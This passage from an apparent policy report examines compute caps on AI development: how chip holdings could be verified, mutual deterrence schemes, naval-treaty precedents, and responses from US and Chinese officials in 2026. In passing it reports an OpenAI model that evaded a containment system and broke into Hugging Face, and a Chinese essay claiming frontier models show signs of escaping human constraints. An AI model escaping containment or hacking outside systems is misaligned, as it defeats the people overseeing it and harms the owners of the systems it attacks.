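Undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Some missed sites could be tolerable under a per-company cap of 250,000. If inspectors missed ten sites of 1,000 chips each, they would undercount by only 4% of the cap.

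Checking compliance on rented chips requires the cloud companies' help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief that gives the views of the board's scientists and not of the UN, describes one possible system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible.

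That system would check one training run at a time, whereas a cap needs a running total for each customer. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and rents 120,000 from one cloud company and 60,000 from another. Its total of 280,000 exceeds a cap of 250,000, but neither cloud company can see that from its own records. Cloud companies in every member country have to file reports, since developers can rent abroad, and somebody has to add them up.

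Company law mostly covers subsidiaries, but joint ventures need a separate rule. If two developers each own half of a venture with 100,000 chips, counting half the chips against each developer's cap gives the right total. But both could then benefit from a single project that uses all 100,000. Counting all the chips against both caps would prevent that, but it would count each chip twice.

Government projects are harder to check, because armies and intelligence agencies don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. The UN board notes that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. A per-country cap has to include the chips in government projects. If a per-company cap left them out, which it could, a government project might end up with more compute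 than any company.

Members have no right to inspect countries outside the agreement, so they would have to rely on export records, satellite imagery and intelligence. Smuggling makes the export records less reliable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander contributed to Plan A, the organisation's proposal for a US–China agreement. The two countries would find most of these chips in giant data centres and trace the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters calculate that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

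A margin of 1.5% would allow the United States more missing compute than China. For China, it would cover about 17,000 chips out of 1.12 million, based on the count cited earlier. The United States has at least seven times as much compute, so the same margin would cover the equivalent of nearly 120,000. China would probably want a limit on the number of missing chips instead of a percentage.

### Methods that work now and methods that need testing

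The UN board thinks outsiders can check some things about AI development now or in the near future, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training. They cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. This favours compute caps over limits on model capabilities.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | How many chips each buyer received | Usable now, less complete for chips sold earlier |
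| Satellite images and power use | The rough size of a large site | Usable now |
| Inspections | Which chips are at a site | Usable now if the host allows them |
| Power meters and network monitors added to existing chips | How hard chips are working and how they communicate | Untested between rival states |
| Checks built into new chips | What the chips are computing | Years away, and experts disagree about whether it is possible |

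Power use is only a rough guide to compute, since newer chips perform more operations per watt. Meters attached to the chips would be more precise, but the board points out that they can't show what a chip is computing. Some recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. The board doubts the feature would withstand every government's attempts to break it.

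Estimates for the more advanced methods vary widely. The board reports that the most optimistic experts expect checks built into chips to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think they are impossible to use between states. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of two to five years of development. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years.

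According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But no government has tried this equipment against a determined rival. The think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build prototypes, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

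A cap on how many chips an entity holds needs little of this equipment, because inspectors only have to count the chips and establish who controls them. A cap on research compute needs much more, because the same chip can both serve customers and train models. Within one country, auditors inside the company could tell which use was which. Between rival countries, Scher and colleagues propose keeping inspectors at declared sites continuously until remote monitoring is good enough. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

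### From suspicion to penalty

Under the same draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The other country has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. If the answer isn't good enough, the first country can ask for a challenge inspection of the suspected site, and the other must let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The draft also voids contracts that stop employees from reporting violations and offers asylum to people who report them.

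Under the draft agreement, challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no country had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by the end of 2024. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with full access to the findings of the agreement's technical staff.

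If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or order the country to give up hardware. The draft's sanctions and military action are for a country that tries to build superintelligence, and would be far too severe for a company 5% over its cap.

A milder penalty would be to make the company switch off some of its permitted chips for as long as it had been over the limit. By the same reasoning as for deposits, if inspectors catch half of all violations, the company would have to switch off more than two permitted chips for each chip over the limit. False alarms are also a problem. If 5% of inspections wrongly report a violation, a country that obeys the rules but receives all 20 challenge inspections can expect one false accusation a year.

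### Idle compute and mutually assured destruction

An agreement can also make its own collapse more dangerous. Plan A is the subject of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. The deal restricts AI research and does not freeze compute, which keeps growing throughout the 2030s. (Later in the scenario, countries limit economic growth with tradable compute allowances, which are closer to per-country caps.)

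Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the extra compute to dry wood piled up inside a city to help its people study an approaching fire. Forethought estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as when the pause began in 2030, and another 100 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033. In 2040 it would take less than a day, so a rival that waited five days for an explanation would be too late.

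The same problem affects some of the limits discussed earlier. Suppose a country lets its developers use only 5% of their compute to make models more capable, and the rule then collapses. The developers could multiply that compute by 20 almost immediately. If the AI Futures Project's estimate also holds for research compute, the developers' research would go about eight times as fast. A cap on chips held leaves more time to respond, since companies would first have to replace the missing chips.

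The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, each side would build its new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted messages. If either side broke the deal, both would lose their new compute and return to roughly where they had started. Kokotajlo hopes they could destroy this compute without bloodshed, whereas an attack on data centres on either country's own soil could start a world war.

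Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a related form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This arrangement doesn't need a treaty, whereas in Plan A the two sides deliberately give each other the means of destruction.

Forethought doubts that a country could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, but it worries most that the country would choose not to strike. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from striking, whereas Plan A requires each side to be willing to strike even though it will lose its own data centres too. To stop the other side from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

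China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country also stores some chips out of its rival's reach, and the United States has a ten-to-one advantage in these. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave China much further behind than doing nothing, which makes the threat easy to doubt, as in the game of chicken.

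Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would do far more damage. Somebody would still have to define a violation. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but contains no decision procedures.

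Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. This is closer to a compute cap. It has two drawbacks. New software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than small, efficient ones that don't. But a government that limits chips first can allow more later, whereas reversing a build-up of chips would mean destroying very valuable property.

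### The naval treaties

The closest precedent for per-country caps is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the main naval powers capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Capital ship limit (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
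| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The members of the Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories, scrapped ships that the treaty listed by name and notified one another of replacements. There were no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so foreign naval attachés could usually find out about it in time, but they couldn't always find out its size. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

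The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed by building more cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 therefore capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy refused those caps.

They dealt with the holdouts through an escalator clause. If an outsider's shipbuilding threatened a member's security, the member could exceed its limit after stating by how much and why, and the other two could then expand in proportion. Under a similar rule for chips, if country A raised its cap of 1 million by 20% because of an outsider, country B could raise its own cap from 600,000 to 720,000. The total would grow, but the ratio between the two caps would stay the same.

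Japan came to resent its ratio and demanded equality. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a new one. The United States, Britain and France signed that treaty anyway. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and had its own escalator clause.

In February 1938 the three countries asked Japan whether it was building anything larger, and Japan refused to say. They invoked the clause at the end of March and raised the limit to 45,000 tons in June. Japan had started building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in November 1937. The three had reacted within five months, but they had badly underestimated the ship's size. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and despite the quick detection, the first American battleship of 45,000 tons did not enter service until 14 months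 later.

AI developers move much faster than shipyards did. In 2024 the company now called SpaceXAI built a data centre with 100,000 chips in about four months. Developers can also make their existing chips three times as effective each year with better methods, and use them to design the next generation, which navies couldn't do with battleships. Governments owned the battleships, whereas private companies own most AI chips and rent them to one another across borders. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because most countries depend on a few foreign factories for advanced chips, while each naval power had its own shipyards.

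Setting a ratio would also be harder. The Washington ratios roughly matched the fleets that already existed, and Japan still left the treaty because of the 5 to 3 ratio. A chip treaty based on existing strength would give the United States 7 to 12 times as much compute as China. If China instead froze its compute at 1.12 million H100-equivalents and the two countries adopted the 5 to 3 ratio, the whole United States could keep about 1.87 million, barely more than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

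## How US officials and lawmakers responded

An agreement that left the whole United States with barely more compute than OpenAI had would reverse American policy. Presidents Biden and Trump both limited how much compute other countries could get, but not how much American developers could use. Officials have talked about pauses, safety rules and international control of AI, but have said hardly anything about capping American companies' compute. Their views on those subjects are the best guide to how they would respond to such a cap.

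### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule is probably the closest any government has come to per-country compute caps.

The Carnegie Endowment had described the debate behind it the month before. Some officials and analysts wanted to keep the best chips within a small group of allies. They expected AI to become extremely powerful within a few years and argued that the United States could manage a race with one serious rival more safely than a race with three or four. Others wanted American companies to sell as widely as possible before China had enough chips to compete. They tended to expect AI to transform the world over decades, so they valued a large market more than a short lead. A third group wanted to trade access to chips for concessions,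 including on safety.

The framework mostly followed the first group. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. All other countries, from Switzerland to Yemen, went into a middle tier with import limits.

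| Who | Limit |
|---|---|
| Each middle-tier country | 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027 |
| Small buyers in those countries | Up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, not counted towards the country's limit |
| Approved companies from those countries | A year-end ceiling of about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |
| Approved US companies | At least 50% of their compute in the United States, at least 75% there and in allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country |

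These limits capped how much compute middle-tier countries and their companies could import, but restricted only where American companies could put their chips. A US company with 1 million H100-equivalents, for example, could place up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, or 140,000 if it doubled its fleet.

The country limit was about 3% of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. According to CSIS, the aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit could not have done that by itself, because a country that used all 49,901 H100s for one project, at 40% of full speed, would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The framework therefore also restricted where companies could train frontier models.

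CSIS calculated that the same allowance would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. Those chips would provide about the same total compute, since each GB300 has almost four times the computing power of an H100. But a fixed limit becomes tighter in relative terms because countries without one keep buying chips.

Critics had several grounds for objecting. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite their support for American security policy. Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026, stood to lose most, as did Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have broken the 7% rule. CSIS also worried that middle-tier countries would turn to open-weight models, of which China was the most active developer, or work together to build their own technology.

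One defence of the limits was that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that telling a country it will probably lose is very different from forbidding it to try. Japan had much the same complaint about its naval ratio, but it had agreed to that ratio, while the middle-tier countries had no say in their limits.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and partner countries. The framework shows how much opposition caps can provoke when one country imposes them on others, but not whether the caps would have worked, because nobody ever had to comply with them.

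### The November 2026 chip rule

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which held that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

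On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close most of the gap. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

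The rule requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At full speed, that many would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

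Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high, but American companies do not need them if they report their shipments. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework.

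The threshold applies to a data centre, or to several that share work over a network, and not to a customer's worldwide total, so it is not quite a per-entity cap, even for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer could in principle rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be enough for many small experiments but much less useful for one large training run, because connecting the sites would probably make them count as one.

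Enforcing the rule will still require much of what a per-entity cap would need. Data centres must identify their customers and their customers' ultimate owners, and somebody has to decide when separate sites count as one. If regulators can do this for Chinese companies that have strong reasons to hide their ownership, they could probably do it for American ones. But if shell companies defeat the rule, a cap on rented compute would be hard to enforce too.

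### Slowing China in order to slow down at home

Some people want tight chip controls on China so that the United States can safely limit its own AI development. Rhodium Group attributes this view to Anthropic and says it follows from taking the danger of recursive self-improvement seriously. If AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to need a limit on how fast it is developed, American developers should have one, but they can accept it safely only if China slows down too. Chip controls are a way to slow China without its consent.

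By the earlier arithmetic, if the leader is moving at half speed, controls that slow the rival by a quarter would double the time the rival needs to catch up.

Huang and others reply that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, because a Chinese developer that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the money and experience to make better ones. If China keeps buying or renting American chips, they argue, it stays dependent on a supplier that the United States controls. Nvidia gains from a policy that allows this, just as Anthropic gains from one that holds back its Chinese competitors. But Huang's argument has some historical support. The Carnegie Endowment notes that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow.

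Rhodium's projections allow a rough test of Huang's claim that strict controls make China's chip production grow quickly and loose ones keep it growing slowly. If he is completely right, the United States has 5 times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, but strict controls give it a larger lead before then, with a ratio of 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 7 to 1. If he is wrong and production grows slowly either way, the ratio in 2030 is 17 to 1 with strict controls and 5 to 1 with loose ones. On these figures, strict controls are at least as good for the American lead up to 2030 whether or not Huang is right.

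Huang's point gets stronger after 2030, since American controls would no longer do much harm to a China that makes its own chips. The point also matters more for a reciprocal cap than for a unilateral one. Most schemes for checking a cap trace chips from a few factories, and most schemes for punishing a violation cut off supplies. Neither works well against a country with its own chip industry. Tight controls could therefore give the United States time to slow down alone while making a later agreement harder to enforce.

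The United States could also offer to relax its controls if China accepted a cap on its total compute. Carnegie's third group would have used access to chips as a bargaining tool. But the administration has not publicly made such an offer, and people who want controls mainly to keep China behind would have little reason to support one.

### What officials said about restraint at home

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the reciprocity problem by a senior official. Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, and that he feared Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. He was talking about a pause, not a compute cap, and he didn't reject it outright. His objection would be much weaker against a pause that China had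 agreed to and that American inspectors could check.

Other officials have made such an agreement look unlikely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. That position would rule out anything like the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has an executive council and international inspectors, but not necessarily a deal in which the United States and China checked each other's compliance.

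Trump's position shifted in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

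These remarks are consistent because Trump accepts some safety measures, dislikes binding rules, and judges both by their effect on the race with China. A unilateral compute cap would be a binding rule and would set the US back in that race. A reciprocal cap might avoid that setback, but it would still be a binding rule, and it would limit computing power, which he wants more of. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that he called for more data centres on the same day he presented his main agreement on AI safety.

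### The White House Accord

That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI in general. Under an order Trump signed the same day, federal agencies must use it.)

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to four layers of control:

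1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

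None of these four layers limits compute, delays training or slows development. A company could comply fully while doubling its compute every few months. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several of the practices already existed at the companies that signed. Those practices had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had first got past a system meant to keep it off the open internet.

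Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House hasn't explained any other sense in which it is binding. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with harmful uses of AI, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. Such a suit might be the most natural way to pursue a company that promised an audit and never had one.

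The people who signed or promoted the accord disagreed about what came next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies already accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but doesn't specify their contents. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that agreement in Congress was "elusive" and that technology had overtaken the House's earlier report on AI.

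The accord may still matter for caps in a small way. The five largest American developers accepted the same obligations at the same time, so none had to go first. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. An auditor who is already inside each company could count its chips as well as test its safeguards. But the obligations were a light burden, so the companies' acceptance of them is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that took away a large part of their compute.

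### The bills in Congress

Most of the bills in Congress on compute would tighten the limits on China. The House has passed one by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, having the Commerce Department track where chips go, and making allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. The tracking proposal is the most useful for a future cap, because inspectors enforcing any limit need to know where the chips are.

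Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders would restrain American developers, in quite different ways.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. The act sets no compute limit, so a developer could hold any number of chips as long as it did not use them to build a banned system. An American law can't bind Chinese developers in China, so the ban would be unilateral until other governments passed their own. *Reason* magazine reported that in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

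Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's harms. This is much closer to a limit on compute, but it restricts construction nationwide rather than the amount of compute each company holds. Google would keep its 5 million H100-equivalents, and a new company would have trouble getting any. A developer could also keep growing by renting capacity from others. The moratorium might therefore appeal more to people who want to slow AI down than to people who worry about concentrated power.

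The moratorium would take effect whether or not other countries acted, but the bill would also ban exports of AI chips and other computing infrastructure to countries without comparable protections. The export ban addresses leakage, since companies that could not put new chips into American data centres would otherwise have a strong reason to put them into foreign ones.

The export condition also gives other countries a reason to pass similar laws, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. That reason would be weaker if China's Huawei had enough chips to export, because a country that lost access to American chips could buy from Huawei instead. The Carnegie Endowment gives an early example of a country turning to China. After the United States restricted chip sales to Saudi Arabia, the kingdom expanded its joint ventures with Chinese AI companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu, now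 called Z.ai.

Neither bill is a conditional commitment of the kind discussed earlier. A reciprocal moratorium would take effect, or stay in effect, only if China also stopped building. That would directly address Vance's question and might attract some lawmakers who would never vote for the US to stop alone, but it would also let China decide whether an American law applied.

### After the election

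Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then, including Lawler's, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and bring bills to a vote, but Trump can veto anything they pass, and they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

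A compute cap has little support even among those who want legislation. In September, Amodei suggested that the government might limit the compute companies use to improve their models, but by November he preferred to block models that became too capable without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, his reason was that such capability thresholds reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing them down. The thresholds would also hurt chipmakers and their investors less, since a compute cap would directly cut demand for chips.

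The states may act sooner. Candidates who promised tougher rules on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, and they do not need Trump's signature. Those rules would mostly be a response to electricity use, water use and local opposition, but they would affect how much compute companies can build in each state. But a company that can't build in Ohio can try Indiana, so state rules are more likely to move compute around the US than to cap it.

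## How Chinese officials and developers responded

Vance objected to a pause because China might not join it. As far as the public record shows, no Chinese official has responded to a proposal for a per-entity compute cap or to either of the draft treaties described earlier. Chinese officials and scholars have said much more about related subjects. Many worry about losing control of AI, but they distrust American calls for a slowdown and want the United States to lift its chip controls.

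### Government and party texts

The Chinese government mostly wants more compute. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to building computing infrastructure for AI and improving how it monitors AI's risks. China also urged other countries to build data centres and computing power faster, and to help poorer countries use AI, in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding diplomatic proposal published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

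At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that China welcomed all parties to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). The signing ceremony for the founding agreement took place in Shanghai on 17 July, the day Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, described his opening remarks as a call for a "symphony of global cooperation". The organisation could one day host talks about compute, but Chinese officials have promoted it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and agree on common rules.

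Chinese regulators share some of Amodei's fears about recursive self-improvement. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September by the national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. It also makes innovation the first priority. The framework is guidance, not law, so it couldn't impose a cap. In CCTV News' *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and adds that companies may earn customers' trust by following it.

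On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. This is a promise of future rules, and safety standards do not necessarily limit compute.

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. An essay in *Qiushi* is not government policy, but the party's leaders would be unlikely to allow such a warning in their main journal if they thought it absurd.

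Qing's essay recommends red lines, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency plans, but not a limit on compute. It asks for more computing power for developing countries, and cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital. Qing wants countries to start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. A compute cap would come late in that sequence, because verifying it requires each country to let a rival count its chips.

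The essay objects to unilateral export controls and to small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. Beijing would probably see Amodei's second step, in which developers in democratic countries agree on limits among themselves, as one of those clubs.

### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

Four days before the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026). Zhong partly blamed the American habit of letting the market lead. Zhong wrote that nobody should refuse to develop AI, but that the world's leading AI companies should develop it prudently and with the necessary guardrails. A company could follow that advice without giving up any chips.

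The Chinese government's first direct reply came on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. When a reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

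Asked to elaborate the next day, Guo was more conciliatory. He said that the faster AI advanced, the sooner governments had to improve their measures against losing control of it. He also said that a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly find an effective solution, and that the UN should be the main channel. He did not mention compute on either day. His second answer is compatible with a reciprocal cap, but he was defending a role for every country, which a deal between Washington and Beijing would not provide either.

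State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow AI down and those who didn't were trying to contain China.

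Amodei had given them some grounds for this. He wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips, and he expected his measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, called this contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The two aims are compatible if the chip controls give China a reason to make a deal, but they do so only if China expects a deal to end them. Amodei proposed keeping the controls during talks and did not offer to lift them in return for a cap.

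Other Chinese analysts questioned the companies' motives. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) lists the compute that Anthropic had recently arranged to buy or rent: $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale, more than $100 billion over ten years from Amazon, and about $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX. It also repeats a report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. This is a fair point about compute, which Anthropic was buying as fast as it could, but it is wrong about training, because Anthropic had disclosed on 1 September that it paused some training for several weeks.

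Some replies left more room for cooperation. Experts interviewed in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argued that the winner of an AI race would not escape the risks. Armstrong and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, and this shared risk is why a self-interested country might accept a cap.

By December the tone had hardened again, at least among some senior scientists. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei's second essay, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "because of one concern or another". Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), so he has influence but was not announcing policy. He wanted regulators to focus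 on making AI systems trustworthy. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) similarly summarizes the experts' position as continuing innovation alongside safety measures.

Not all prominent Chinese scientists agree with Gao. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing in a statement on red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. A government would need something like this registration before it could enforce a cap, though registration alone would not limit anyone's compute. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence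 until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

### Equal caps, equal cuts and a shared ceiling

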